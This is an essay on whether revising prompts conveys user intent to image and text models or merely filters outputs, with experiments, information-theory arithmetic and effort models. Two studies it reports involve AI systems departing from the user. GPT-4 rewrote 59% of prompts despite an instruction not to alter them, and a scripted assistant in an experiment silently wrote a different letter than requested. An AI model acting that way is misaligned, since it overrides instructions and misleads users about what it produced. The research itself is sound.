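# Does repeated revision convey what users want to generative models, or only filter their outputs?

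## The refinement loop and three explanations of a satisfied user

Generative models are programs that produce text, images, sound or computer code in response to a request, usually called a prompt. Many users reword the prompt or run it again, compare the results, and continue until they have something they will use.

With each revision, the user says a little more and the results seem to get closer. The user may be explaining what they want to the model, but they may also be generating outputs until a good one turns up, or coming to like whatever they get. The difference matters to people who build these tools and in copyright law, where artists have argued that a long series of revised prompts makes them the author of the resulting image.

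### One turn of the loop

Each pass starts from an intent, which is what the user wants from the output, including details the user never states or has not yet decided. In *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning*, Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues (2024) start from Norman's older model of how people use computers, in which a person sets a goal, forms an intention, works out the actions, carries them out, and then perceives, interprets and evaluates what the system did. They argue that most interface research took the intention as given. The designer of a "bold" button, for example, didn't need to know why the writer wanted bold type. With a generative model, the intention is nearly all that the user supplies. Their example is the prompt "Write a toast for Taylor", from a user who has in mind a best friend's retirement party, about five minutes of speech, some humour and a mention of golf.

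In *IntentFlow*, Kim, Son and colleagues (2025) draw on communication research to make a related distinction between a user's goal, such as writing a cover letter, and their finer preferences about tone, order and length. The goal tends to be explicit and stable, while the preferences are often partly unconscious, and they emerge, change or fade as the person works.

So the user has an intent, writes a request, receives an output and judges it. Three moves can follow. A revision is a changed request that the user sends after seeing an output. Resampling means running the same request again to get a different random output. Or the user accepts. (Some give up, and a survey of people who kept their result will miss them.)

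Suppose a volunteer needs a poster for a book sale and cares about ten details. The first request covers four: the words "Book sale, Saturday 10 to 4", a portrait format, a stack of old books, and a cat asleep on top. Another four are clear to the volunteer but missing from the request: the poster should look drawn rather than photographed, the cat should be grey, the background should be dark green, and a strip at the bottom should stay blank for sponsors' names. The volunteer hasn't decided the last two, which are the style of lettering and whether the mood is funny or nostalgic. The specification gap is the difference between what the user wants and what the request specifies, which for this poster is six details.

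Gaps like this are common even when people know exactly what they are supposed to ask for. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) cites an experiment in which hired annotators had complete instructions to pass on through a chat interface, but did so in full only 34% of the time.

### Why the same request gives different results

Much of the variation is deliberate. A text model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats. Always selecting the most likely token makes the output repetitive, and purely random draws make it poor. Most models therefore draw at random from probabilities adjusted by a setting called temperature, as *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains. One different token early on can change the rest of the text. Some variation also comes from the computing system itself and persists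 when sampling is switched off, according to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026).

Many image models start with random noise and remove it in steps, guided by the user's prompt. A number called the seed determines the starting noise. Midjourney's image generator uses a new random seed each time unless the user chooses one, according to the company's help page *Seeds*.

When a request leaves out a detail that the picture has to show, such as a cat's colour, the model fills it in with something its training has made likely. Randomness alone therefore does not explain why the volunteer's first poster has a ginger cat on a cream background. OpenAI's *GPT-Image-2.6 prompting guide* gives a current example, a request for a paper-cut picture of a football team celebrating in a stadium, which leaves the trophy, uniforms and lettering open. OpenAI ran the same request at three levels of a setting that controls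 how much the model plans. One trophy had a crown and another a laurel wreath, and at the highest level the sign was in the stands instead of in front of the team.

The default is often what the user would have asked for anyway. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, left plausible requirements out of prompts for three text models from 2024 and early 2025. In 41.1% of cases, the model still met the missing requirement at least 98% of the time. The figure was 70.7% for formatting requirements and only 22.9% for conditional ones, such as a weather warning in travel advice. The volunteer can reasonably leave legible lettering to the model, but not the blank strip.

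A product may also add details the user didn't ask for, before the image model receives the request. In an example from OpenAI, the user requests a grey tabby hugging an otter with an orange scarf, and an automatic rewriting step adds that the animals are "cute and friendly" and that the picture has a "warm, heartwarming style".

### What carries over from one attempt to the next

In a memoryless system, earlier requests and outputs have no effect on the next output. For *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (2024), Jahani, Manning and colleagues ran an experiment with such a system in December 2023 and told participants that it had no memory. A request that says only "Make it greener" doesn't work in such a system, because the model has no access to the earlier output. The user has to send the whole description again with the green added. The user can still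 learn between attempts, but the model does not, and what the user learns affects the output only through the new wording.

Conversational systems take the earlier turns as input. The underlying model may still have no memory between requests. OpenAI's *Conversation state* describes each text request as "independent and stateless", and an application creates a conversation by sending the earlier messages along with the new one. "Greener" can then refer to the previous poster. So can "try again", which at least indicates that the poster was wrong, whereas resampling gives a memoryless system no information.

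Editing systems change an existing output. If the volunteer likes the cat's pose, the next version can keep it without anyone describing it, which helps with details that are hard to put into words. Editing doesn't always preserve these details, and OpenAI advises users to restate critical constraints if the result drifts.

Users may not know which kind of system they are using. Under the default setting described in OpenAI's *Image generation* documentation, the model decides whether to make a new picture or edit one already in the conversation. Given the same follow-up message, it can therefore start from the old poster or from fresh noise.

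In a mixed-initiative interface, either the user or the system can take the next step, for example by asking, suggesting or correcting. The system in *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) shows users visual questions before it generates an image. Users spent most of their effort picking answers and rewrote little text.

### Three routes to "yes, that one"

Say the volunteer accepts the tenth poster and is delighted with it. What happened in between?

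One possibility is transmission, where information about the user's intent reached the model and made intended outputs more likely on the next attempt. The volunteer noticed the ginger cat and the photographic look, and added "ink drawing, grey cat, dark green background, blank strip at the bottom". If this is the explanation, the last request is reliably better than the first. If each were run a hundred times, the last would produce more posters that the volunteer would have wanted from the start.

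Filtering can satisfy the user without any such improvement. The user rejects and selects outputs, while each attempt's chance of giving the intended one stays the same. If one poster in ten is right, ten attempts have about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of producing at least one right poster. The volunteer may have changed the wording every time and feel that the changes led to the right poster. Making a second poster for next month's sale would show that they didn't, because it would take about as many tries as the first.

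Another explanation is intent shift, a change in what the user wants caused by seeing the model's outputs. The volunteer sees the ginger cat against cream, finds it charming, and no longer wants the grey and the green. Intent shift also includes settling a detail that was left open, as when a user with no mood in mind sees a comic poster and decides the mood should be comic. If this explanation is right, the accepted output will differ from the original intent, but the user will be no less satisfied. Depending on the case, the user may have discovered something better or merely given in, and the volunteer may well be right to prefer the ginger cat.

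All three explanations can apply within one session. *A Word is Worth a Thousand Pictures* (Kulkarni, Druga and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which 14 employees of a technology company designed party invitations in pairs, using an image model that returned eight pictures per prompt. One participant found the model's Cheshire Cats "a little terrifying" and reworded the prompt to make them festive, which is at least an attempt at transmission. Another looked over a set of results and picked the astronaut with the party hat. A third asked for a doodle, got an art style they had not imagined, and looked for more of it.

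Asking these people whether they liked the result would not distinguish the explanations, because they would say yes under each one. Yang and colleagues observe that an end user's prompts usually count as successful once they yield one satisfactory response. This standard doesn't take into account how the response came about. Satisfaction is an unreliable measure even of quality. Participants in the invitation study rated their designs as more creative with the image model than with image search, 3.6 against 3.0 on a five-point scale. Two expert designers who did not know which tool had produced each invitation found no significant difference, though a study this small could easily miss a modest one.

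### Observations that separate them

Four kinds of observation can do what a satisfaction rating cannot. None of them settles the matter alone.

| Observation | Transmission predicts | Filtering predicts | Intent shift predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to a known target | The typical attempt gets closer | Only the best attempt so far gets closer | Nothing, since the target is fixed |
| Comparison with an intention recorded beforehand | The accepted output fits the record | The accepted output fits the record | The accepted output departs from the record and the user prefers it |
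| Replaying prompts on fresh random draws | Later prompts do better on average | Later prompts do no better | Later prompts may fit the new intent better, but not the recorded one |
| Comparison with blind edits | The user's edits do better | Blind edits do as well | Nothing definite |

A target-matching experiment gives users a known target to reproduce, so that researchers can measure closeness to the goal. Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, took their target images from the very model that participants would then use, and allowed five attempts. The reason for this choice lies in how they break down a disappointing result:

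(best conceivable output − output obtained) = (best conceivable − best the model can produce) + (best the model can produce − output obtained)

If the model cannot draw legible lettering, no revision will fix the poster, and the loss falls in the first bracket on the right. That bracket is zero when the target came from the model itself. The remaining loss measures steerability, which is how well users can guide a model to a particular output that it can produce. Participants were not given the random seed behind the target, just as a user with a picture in mind does not know which seed would produce it. A limitation of the design is that it leaves no details undecided, whereas the volunteer has no finished poster to copy.

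Recording the intention first keeps the task more realistic. In *When History Overrides Intent*, Yang (2026) had 360 people work through an investment scenario with a scripted assistant. All of them chose to withdraw completely and asked for a letter cancelling the investment. The assistant gave 60 of them a letter that only suspended it, without marking the change. Forty-five sent that letter. Afterwards, 34 of the 45 said they wanted suspension, while 11 still said they wanted cancellation. Counting sent letters would have classed all 45 cases as successes.

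The same experiment shows why a before-and-after comparison needs a control group. Among the 60 people whose assistant wrote the cancellation letter, 26 also said at the end that they preferred suspension. People change their minds for reasons unrelated to a substituted output. For the poster, the record should also note what is undecided, or a late choice of lettering will look like a preference held from the start.

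Replaying prompts controls for chance variation between images. Jahani and colleagues generated ten images from every prompt and averaged their similarity to the target, so a single lucky image had little effect. Weeks later they submitted the prompts again, both to the model each participant had used and to an alternative, so that they could change the model while keeping the wording fixed. Replay is straightforward when the system has no memory, but a fair replay on a conversational system has to include the earlier turns, and an editing system also needs the starting image.

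A prompt can also improve by luck. Someone who tries five phrasings at random and keeps the best will probably have a better prompt than the first, and it will still be better when it is run again. A blind-edit control measures what retrying achieves alone by having something that has not seen the target rewrite the prompts. Vafa and colleagues gave a language model each participant's first prompt and asked for variations, without showing it the target or any of the images. With the same number of attempts, the blind rewrites achieved 52% of the improvement that people made between their first and best images, on image models from 2022 to 2024. The other 48% is not necessarily due to transmission, since a language model and a person also write prompts differently. But without this control, a study could have attributed the whole improvement to the users' corrections.

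## How much a revision or a choice can tell a model

Information theory measures information in bits, each of which halves the number of equally likely possibilities. If a cat is equally likely to be grey or ginger, the word "grey" carries one bit. Singling out one of four equally likely possibilities takes two bits, one of eight takes three, and one of N takes log₂ N.

When the possibilities are not equally likely, an answer with probability p carries −log₂ p bits. Suppose the model draws a ginger cat 95% of the time and a grey one otherwise. A request for a ginger cat carries only 0.07 bits, because the model would probably have drawn one anyway, while a request for a grey cat carries 4.3 bits.

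A pick from a grid of four images therefore carries at most two bits, and a pick from the eight pictures in the party-invitation experiment at most three. It can easily carry less, because a user who likes all the options equally picks at random, and *Information, entropy and the paradox of choice* (2024) treats such a choice as carrying minimal information about preferences. A pick also conveys nothing about details that the options share, so a user shown four ginger cats cannot indicate a preference for grey by picking one of them.

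These bits reach the model only if the system uses the choice. Downloading the third poster from a memoryless tool has no effect on the fourth. Words can be wasted in the same way. Jahani and colleagues tested a memoryless system. Many participants wrote second prompts that referred back to their first, and average similarity to the target fell on that attempt.

### Ten details

A simplified version of the book-sale poster has ten details with two options each, and the volunteer has already decided all ten. The request mentions none of them, so the model in effect flips a separate coin for each. The volunteer always recognises a right detail.

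With pure resampling, each poster always has a 1 in 2¹⁰ chance of being right, so the volunteer needs 1,024 attempts on average. Telling the model that a poster was wrong would hardly help, because that result was almost certain and carries only about 0.0014 bits of information. Even a system that never repeated a rejected combination would need about 512 attempts on average.

Naming details is much faster, because each one the model follows halves the average number of attempts needed. With four details in the request, the average falls to 64 attempts, and with eight it falls to four. A volunteer who adds one detail per turn finishes within ten turns.

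The volunteer can also get the poster they want without describing anything. Suppose the tool redraws the details one at a time, in order, and the volunteer only answers "keep" or "redo". Each detail takes two draws on average, so the poster takes about 20. Biologists call this kind of process cumulative selection because each round of choosing starts from the result of the last.

| Method | What carries over to the next attempt | Average number of attempts |
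|---|---|---|
| Resampling | Nothing | 1,024 |
| Resampling without repeats | A list of rejected posters | About 512 |
| Selecting one detail at a time | The details selected so far | About 20 |
| Naming one detail per turn | The details named so far | 10 at most |
| Marking every right detail on each poster | All the marked details | About 5 |

So selection can convey intent if the system keeps the user's choices, but it only filters outputs if the system discards them. Once the volunteer's choices have settled five of the ten details, a poster that leaves the other five to chance is right one time in 32 instead of one time in 1,024, even though the volunteer has written nothing.

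In a random grid of four posters, each poster has five of the ten details right on average, and the best of the four averages 6.6. The volunteer can improve on 6.6 if the tool builds the next grid from the chosen poster, but if the tool starts from fresh noise, the next four posters average five again.

Wen, Ma and Liang (2026), in *Priced Guidance*, measured how many bits current models need to reach a much harder target, the central idea of a research paper published too recently for them to have seen. The model asks multiple-choice questions and assigns a probability to each answer. A second model that has access to the target picks the answers, and picking an answer with probability p counts as −log₂ p bits. *Priced Guidance* proves that if the picks total K bits, the first model would reach the idea without guidance with a probability of at least 2⁻ᴷ. As with the poster, this is because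 a model that picked its own answers at random, with the probabilities it had assigned, would occasionally pick all the same answers as the second model.

Across 87 papers from May to September 2026, the best single model, Fable 5.1, needed a median of 69.9 bits of information to produce a paper's idea. That equals about 35 picks from a grid of four, if each pick conveyed the maximum of two bits. The theorem guarantees only a success rate of about one in 10²¹ for unguided attempts, though the true rate could be higher. Reproducing a summary of the idea word for word took far more information. For the one model on which this could be measured, the median was 1,147 bits, compared with 102 for the idea alone. So a user who would accept any of many versions has much less to convey than one who wants a particular version.

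Picking also took more bits when the right answer was not among the options. In Opus 5's successful runs, about a fifth of the keyword choices needed a hint about the word's first letters because none of the suggested phrases fitted. Those choices accounted for 45% of the bits used on keywords.

### Ignored instructions, lost details and details that interact

The ten-turn figure assumes that the model obeys every instruction. If each named detail instead comes out right 90% of the time, a complete prompt produces an entirely correct poster with probability 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, and the volunteer needs about three tries with it. At 80%, the volunteer needs about nine. Resampling is therefore useful here, even though most of the improvement comes from telling the model the details.

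An editing system that keeps what is already right does better, because the volunteer only has to repeat the instructions that failed. If each instruction works 80% of the time, getting ten details right takes 12.5 turns on average. But if each edit also has a 5% chance of spoiling any given earlier detail, the poster is completely right after ten successful edits in a row only about 10% of the time.

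The assumption that features are independent can easily fail. Suppose the current poster has black lettering on cream, and the volunteer would most like white lettering on dark green. White on cream is illegible, and black on dark green is nearly illegible. If the volunteer changes one color at a time and keeps only what looks better, they will reject both changes and stay with black on cream. With a written request, they could change both colors at once.

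Peck and Waxman (2025), in *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?*, discuss a model of this problem from evolutionary biology. In this model, called the NK model, a population starts from a random genome and keeps single mutations that raise fitness. The population always reaches the best possible genome if the sites in the genome do not interact, but if every site interacts with every other, it soon reaches a point where any single change lowers fitness. For a genome of five million sites, this happens after about 17 beneficial mutations, when nearly the whole sequence is still the original random one.

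Posters presumably fall somewhere between these extremes, but the result is still a reason for caution in interpreting a user's final satisfaction. A volunteer who wouldn't change any single thing about a poster may have chosen very little of it, and the rest may come from the model's first random draw.

### Why a rational user may stop early

So far the volunteer has kept going until everything is right. For real users, each revision takes time and effort, and Castro, Gao and Martin (2023) model how users should respond to that in *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls*.

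They reduce the user's preference to one number, such as how long an abstract should be or how crowded the poster's design should be. Preferences across the population follow a bell curve. The AI's prior, which is its estimate before the user has said anything, is that same curve, so a user who gives no information gets the default output, which matches the average preference.

The user can send a signal, a noisy version of the true preference. A more precise signal costs more. The AI combines the signal with its prior and returns its best estimate:

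output = (1 − w) × signal + w × default

Here w is the noise variance divided by the sum of the noise and population variances. It runs from 1, when the signal is useless, towards 0, when the signal is nearly exact. The user wants to minimise the expected squared error of the output plus a communication penalty, λ × (−½ ln w), where λ is the weight on communication. The user can also do the task alone, with no error but a fixed penalty Γ.

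If the population variance and λ are both 1, a user whose preference lies one standard deviation from the average has an expected squared error of exactly w. Accepting the default gives an error of 1. Halving w takes half a bit of information, which is equivalent to about 0.35 of error whatever the value of w. The first halving reduces the error by 0.5, so it is worthwhile. The second would reduce it by only 0.25, so the user stops at w = ½ and gets an output that is, on average, halfway between the default and what they wanted.

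The same reasoning applies to anyone who works with the AI in this model. Each halving of the error takes the same number of bits but removes less error than the one before, and conveying the preference exactly would take infinitely many bits. It is therefore sensible to stop short of the intended output, even for someone who knows what they want and how the AI will respond.

Where people stop depends on how unusual they are. With Γ set at 1.1 for illustration, the formulas give these results:

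| Distance from the average preference, in standard deviations | Best course | Expected squared error | Cost of effort | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Accept the default | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.85 | Accept the default | 0.72 | 0 | 0.72 |
| 1 | Say more | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.85 |
| 1.5 | Say more | 0.39 | 0.62 | 1.01 |
| 2 | Work alone | 0 | 1.10 | 1.10 |

With these effort settings, about 61% of users accept the default, 33% say more and 6% work alone. People with common preferences do best overall, because the default is already close to what they want. People with unusual preferences put in more effort, which gets them a closer match. People in between, like the user at 0.85, get the largest errors, because their preferences differ noticeably from the default but not enough to be worth explaining.

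If communication takes four times as much effort, about 71% accept the default, 29% work alone, and the middle group disappears because nobody finds it worthwhile to say more. Easier ways of expressing a preference make the middle group larger.

Castro and colleagues also consider a model whose training gives it a prior that underrepresents unusual preferences. Users with common preferences gain almost nothing from this bias, since they take the default either way. Nearly all the loss falls on users with uncommon preferences, who have to either say more to get the same result or give up on the AI.

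This model covers only transmission. It compresses a whole session into one signal, and the AI returns a single best estimate instead of a random draw, so the user can't resample or choose among outputs. The user also decides whether to use the AI before trying it, although a simulated version in which people try it first shows similar effects on the diversity of outputs. Because the model puts all preferences on one scale, it leaves out the interactions between details that can trap someone who revises step by step.

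### Effort and diminishing returns

Jahani and colleagues use a simpler model, in which quality depends on the generative model's capacity θ, the user's skill s and the user's effort x.

quality = 1 − exp(−θsx)

Effort costs kx, and the user chooses x to make quality minus cost as large as possible. The best stopping point is where one more unit of effort adds exactly what it costs, so θs × exp(−θsx) = k. Solving this gives

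best effort = ln(θs/k) / (θs)

best quality = 1 − k/(θs)

With θ and s both at 0.5 and k at 0.05, the user puts in 6.4 units of effort and stops at a quality of 0.80. One more unit would add 0.044 to quality, less than the 0.05 penalty for the effort. As in the other model, the user could get closer but reasonably chooses not to.

The formulas require θs to be greater than k. Below that point, the burden of even the first bit of effort outweighs its benefit, so the user makes no effort and quality is zero. In Castro and colleagues' model, by contrast, a user who says nothing receives a default that may suit them well, which is closer to how current systems behave.

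The effort model is a reasonable picture of diminishing returns, but it also has trouble describing how people respond to better AI. Jahani and colleagues write that users put in more effort as the model's capacity rises. Their formula gives this result only while θs is less than about 2.7 times k, which means effort must be a fairly large burden, yet they justify their assumptions by saying that this burden is close to zero. In the example, doubling θ to 1 lowers the optimal effort from 6.4 to 4.6 and raises quality at the optimum to 0.90. If the user had kept effort at 6.4, quality would have reached 0.96. In their experiment, however, people with the newer model wrote longer prompts and got better results by doing so.

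It also cannot distinguish transmission from filtering. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, filtering gives at least one success in n attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is approximately 1 − exp(−pn) for small p. This is the same curve, with attempts in place of effort and p in place of θs. A session in which the best result improves quickly and then levels off could therefore come from a user who is explaining better and better, or from one who is only regenerating the output.

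Both models also assume that the user's preference stays fixed. Castro and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest that the pull towards the default could become stronger if AI outputs reshape people's tastes. In the earlier example, the user's preference is at one standard deviation. If the output lands at 0.5 and seeing it moves their preference from 1 to 0.6, the squared error falls from 0.25 to 0.01, even though the model has received no further information.

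## Putting an intention into words

Both models represent communication as a quantity of bits or effort. In practice, the volunteer has to write a sentence, and choosing a good one requires some idea of how the generative model will respond to it.

### The gulf of envisioning

Before generative models, researchers described two places where people get stuck with software. Norman's gulf of execution lies between what a user intends and the actions the system offers, as when someone wants a bold heading but can't find the button. The gulf of evaluation lies between what the system produces and the user's understanding of how it came about, as when the whole page turns bold along with the heading and the user can't tell why.

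Subramonyam and colleagues argue that language models narrow the gulf of execution, because users no longer have to work out a sequence of commands. But these models may widen the gulf of evaluation, because their outputs depend partly on chance. If the volunteer gets a ginger cat, they can't tell from the poster whether the cause was the wording, the model's default or the random draw.

They add a third gulf, the gulf of envisioning, which is the distance between what a person first intends and a prompt that anticipates how the model's abilities and training can produce a good result. With ordinary software, people can often imagine the result of an action before they take it. For example, a writer might shorten a long section heading before typing it because they can picture how clumsy it would look on the page. Designers help by using familiar metaphors such as the clipboard. Users of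 language models have much less to go on, and often the only way to find out what a prompt does is to run it. So the volunteer may learn something from the first few posters even if none of them is acceptable.

The gulf has three parts, each of them something the user doesn't know:

| What the user doesn't know | Poster example | Name in 2024 | Name in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the task should be | Whether to ask for a finished poster or only for the drawing | Capability gap | Intentionality gap |
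| How to instruct the model | Which words will produce a blank strip at the bottom | Instruction gap | Instruction gap |
| What output to expect | Whether the lettering will be legible | Intentionality gap | Capability gap |

*Envisioning* (Subramonyam and Seifert, 2025) presents a later account based on protocols of people prompting generative AI. It keeps the three questions but swaps two of the names, so "capability gap" means different things in the two papers.

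Better wording directly addresses only the second gap. A volunteer who hasn't decided on a mood can't convey one by rephrasing, and one who expects small print that the model can't render may rewrite a good prompt several times. Subramonyam and colleagues are fairly pessimistic about closing the gulf by trial and error. They compare it to a guessing game such as "20 questions", which is slow for long outputs, and note that people tend to fixate on the first examples they see.

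### Revisions that change little

*Why Johnny Can't Prompt* (Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues, 2023) described how people without AI expertise try and fail to design prompts. Models have improved greatly since, but *How to Ask the AI* (2026), a survey of prompting from the user's side, still describes writing an effective prompt as a skilled process that can challenge experienced users.

Part of the difficulty is that a revision may not change the output. In *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025), participants revised a default instruction for a language model, and the researchers compared the model's outputs under the default and final instructions on 20 held-out questions. With a baseline interface, the revisions changed an average of only 3.25 of the 20 outcomes, and four participants' revisions changed none. With an interface for building up test cases alongside the instruction, the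 average was 4.25 and every participant changed at least one outcome, though the difference in averages could be due to chance. Participants in the baseline condition therefore improved at most about a sixth of the outcomes on average, though some of the unchanged answers may already have been fine.

In *From Prompts to Worlds* (2026), users of a system that generates 3D environments added constraints, quantities and context when the result didn't match what they wanted. When these additions had no predictable effect, several users decided that fine adjustments were useless and rewrote the whole prompt each time, treating every attempt as a fresh experiment. This is still revision, but users learn much less from one attempt that they can apply to the next, because they no longer know which change caused which difference.

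### Ten attempts at one picture

Jahani and colleagues tested whether revising their wording helps people get closer to what they want. They recruited 2,059 people in December 2023 and analysed the 1,893 who met their requirements, which included submitting at least ten prompts. Each participant saw one of 15 target images and had 25 minutes to reproduce it as closely as possible. Participants received $4, and the best-performing fifth received another $8.

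The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three systems without telling them which. The systems were OpenAI's DALL-E 2, its successor DALL-E 3, and a version of DALL-E 3 in which GPT-4 silently rewrote every prompt before the image model received it.

The researchers scored each prompt by generating ten new images from it and averaging their similarity to the target. They measured similarity with CLIP, a neural network that represents images as lists of numbers. Images that look alike or show similar things get similar lists, and a perfect match scores 1. A second measure, designed to match human judgement more closely, gave much the same results.

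DALL-E 3 users scored 0.0164 higher than DALL-E 2 users on average, a small difference of about a fifth of a standard deviation. Their prompts were also 24% longer, and this gap widened over the session. Nouns and adjectives made up nearly the same share of the words in both groups, which suggests that the extra words added description rather than padding.

DALL-E 3 users had both a better model and different prompts. Replaying each group's prompts on both models separates the two. The table shows the average scores relative to DALL-E 2 users' prompts on DALL-E 2:

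| | Run on DALL-E 2 | Run on DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts by DALL-E 2 users | 0 | +0.0084 |
| Prompts by DALL-E 3 users | +0.0020 | +0.0164 |

The same DALL-E 2 prompts did 0.0084 better on DALL-E 3, which is about 51% of the total difference. On DALL-E 3, the prompts written for it did another 0.0079 better, or 48% (the percentages don't add up to 100 because of rounding). The second estimate is less certain. If the prompts made no difference, a gap of at least 0.0079 would still appear about one time in 40. The prompts by DALL-E 3 users had no reliable advantage on the older model.

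The split compares the users of two models, averaged over all ten attempts. It doesn't compare people's first and last attempts, so it doesn't show that half of what they gain by revising comes from their wording. DALL-E 2 users revised their prompts too, and anything they gained by it is part of the baseline.

As participants revised their prompts, scores rose by about 0.0011 per attempt on DALL-E 2 and 0.0021 on DALL-E 3. From the first attempt to the tenth, the total gains were roughly 0.010 and 0.019, or 0.12 and 0.23 standard deviations. Each participant used the same model throughout, and the scores are averages, so this gain must come from the wording rather than from filtering. These figures don't show how much of the improvement required knowledge of the target, because rewriting a prompt without that knowledge can also improve it.

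More detail didn't always help. The paper illustrates its scores with three participants' images of an abstract painting of crossing red and blue lines. The closest image came from a short prompt that compared the shape to the # symbol. The least similar came from a much longer prompt that described two intersecting X's and a square tilted by 35 degrees. These are single images, so chance may explain the order, but "#" conveys a complicated arrangement in a single character.

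General experience with the technology didn't help much either. Frequent programmers did worse on average, as did people who used generative AI more. The participants who did best tended to keep each prompt close to the previous version, although after a poor result a moderate change worked better than a minimal one. These are correlations, and someone who starts with a good prompt also has more reason to keep it.

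Luck also affected how people revised. The researchers used ten extra images per prompt to tell when a participant had seen an unusually good or bad result for that wording. After a lucky image, people kept more of their prompt and made the next one slightly longer, and it scored better than those of unlucky participants. Unlucky participants were more likely to move away from wording that typically produced better images than the one they saw. The effect didn't last, and luck on the first attempt made no clear difference to the session as a whole.

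### When the system rewrites the request

People using the newer model did only 0.0069 better than DALL-E 2 users when GPT-4 rewrote their prompts, compared with 0.0164 better when it didn't. The rewriting removed 58% of the newer model's benefit, with a margin of error from 40% to 76%. Jahani and colleagues found that GPT-4 often added irrelevant details or slightly changed what the participant had asked for.

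These participants wrote prompts about as long as those of the other DALL-E 3 users. So they had probably included about as much description, and some of it got lost or diluted before reaching the image model.

The true loss may be larger, because GPT-4 also rewrote prompts in the comparison group. OpenAI's system had no way to turn rewriting off, so the researchers put a hidden instruction before each prompt telling GPT-4 not to change it. GPT-4 still altered 59% of the prompts, though usually less than it did without the instruction.

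On the other hand, copying a picture is close to the worst case for a rewriter that adds attractive details, since every detail is already fixed. The volunteer, who has no view yet on lettering or mood, might welcome suggestions. The result also comes from a 2023 rewriter, and a current one could be much better at leaving a precise request alone. The underlying problem is that a rewriter can't easily tell whether the user is undecided about a detail or just hasn't mentioned it, and it can overwrite details the user did specify.

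### What people do without a target

Participants in an experiment have to keep going for ten attempts. *Human Learning by Model Feedback* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2023) examines what people do of their own accord, using public prompts sent to Midjourney between January and March 2023. After cleaning, the dataset contained 169,620 prompts from 30,394 people. The researchers grouped consecutive prompts that shared enough words into 107,051 threads, each meant to contain one person's attempts at one picture.

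Most people didn't revise for long. The average thread had 1.58 prompts, and only 645 threads, or 0.6%, had ten or more. Repeated editing was not the norm for these image users, although earlier research cited in *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026), a study of prompts for stories, found that it was for users of language models. The trends below come from the 645 long threads, so they describe unusually persistent users.

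In these threads, prompts grew longer as the user went on, and their sentences became longer and more complex. This would make sense if people were looking at the picture, noticing what they had left out and adding it.

Other changes are harder to explain that way. After an initial drop, the share of "magic words" rose. These are popular terms, such as "8K", "beautiful" and "highly detailed", that describe nothing in particular in the scene. People also repeated words more often, and their prompts became more predictable, with lower perplexity, meaning that a language model assigned them a higher probability. Don-Yehiya and colleagues take these changes as a sign that users were adopting wording that Midjourney handles well.

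They found similar differences between prompts that led to an accepted image and prompts that didn't. Midjourney returned four pictures per prompt, and users could ask for a larger version of one they liked. The researchers treated that request as a sign of satisfaction. Successful prompts averaged 16.7 words, compared with 14.8 for the rest, and magic words made up 10.9% of their words, compared with 9.6%. These differences are real but small. A classifier given only the text of the prompt predicted whether the user had asked for an enlargement with 58% accuracy, compared with 50% by chance.

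Don-Yehiya and colleagues conclude that users add missing details and also adapt to the model, but they don't estimate how much each contributes. Falling perplexity is weaker evidence of adaptation than it first appears. They note that longer texts tend to have lower perplexity, so the fall could be a by-product of added detail. They also measured perplexity with GPT-2, an early text model, not with Midjourney. Magic words are better evidence, because their share rose even after correcting for length.

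The researchers also found that short initial prompts grew and long ones shrank, ending at about the same length. They suggest that there is a range of good lengths, which people reach from either direction. Some of this pattern comes from the method, though, because they sorted threads by whether the last prompt was longer than the first, and a prompt that starts out long has more room to shrink.

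A larger limitation is that nobody knows what these users wanted. The logs make it very unlikely that people were changing their wording at random, but we can't tell from them whether later prompts produced the intended picture more often, because a person can revise in a consistent direction without getting closer to the picture they want.

Conversations between people go the other way. In a repeated reference game, one player describes a picture so that a partner can pick it out from a set, and both then learn whether the partner chose correctly. Over several rounds, the descriptions become much shorter and the pair develops its own labels. Don-Yehiya and colleagues regard prompting as a version of this game in which only one player can learn, because the Midjourney model stays frozen. Two friends could come to call the volunteer's design "the sleepy one". A system without memory can't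 learn such a label, so the volunteer can shorten the prompt only by leaving something out or finding a more efficient phrase.

The same drift occurred in the 3D system, where participants' prompts over time took on the stylistic terms, spatial framing and lighting vocabulary of AI-written scripts. *From Prompts to Worlds* concludes that people adapted to the system's language rather than the reverse.

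### Is learning the model's idiom transmission?

Suppose the volunteer asks for a poster that "looks drawn" and keeps getting photographs with a pencil effect. They try "ink and wash illustration", and the next few posters look drawn. The volunteer still wants the same thing but has found words that the model responds to. This is transmission, even though the volunteer did all the learning, because the new words convey the intent and make the intended poster more likely.

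"8K" is a harder case. It has no bearing on the colour of the cat or the blank strip, and if it improves the poster, it would probably improve almost anyone's poster. It does express part of the volunteer's intent, which is to have an attractive poster. But nearly every user shares that preference and the model could have defaulted to it, so stating it conveys almost no information.

So phrases that just ask for the output to look good can make acceptable outputs much more common while conveying almost nothing about the particular user. Because they raise the chance of success on each attempt, using them is less like filtering than like finding a setting the developer could have turned on for everyone.

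One way to tell the cases apart is to give the same edit to someone with a different target. Adding "grey cat" does nothing for someone who wants a picture of a bridge, but "highly detailed" may help them just as much. A target-matching experiment could do this systematically by moving each participant's added words into prompts for another picture. Any improvement that remains comes from general idiom, and the rest depended on the target. A blind-edit control works similarly, because a rewriter that hasn't seen the target can supply the idiom but can only guess the details.

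Prompts by DALL-E 3 users had no reliable advantage on DALL-E 2. This could be because those users had picked up phrases that work only on DALL-E 3, or because they had added details that DALL-E 2 couldn't follow, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the prompting effect came from model-specific phrasing. Jahani and colleagues prefer the second explanation, and it is supported by the fact that the prompts were longer but had the same share of nouns and adjectives. They didn't test which kinds of change improved the scores.

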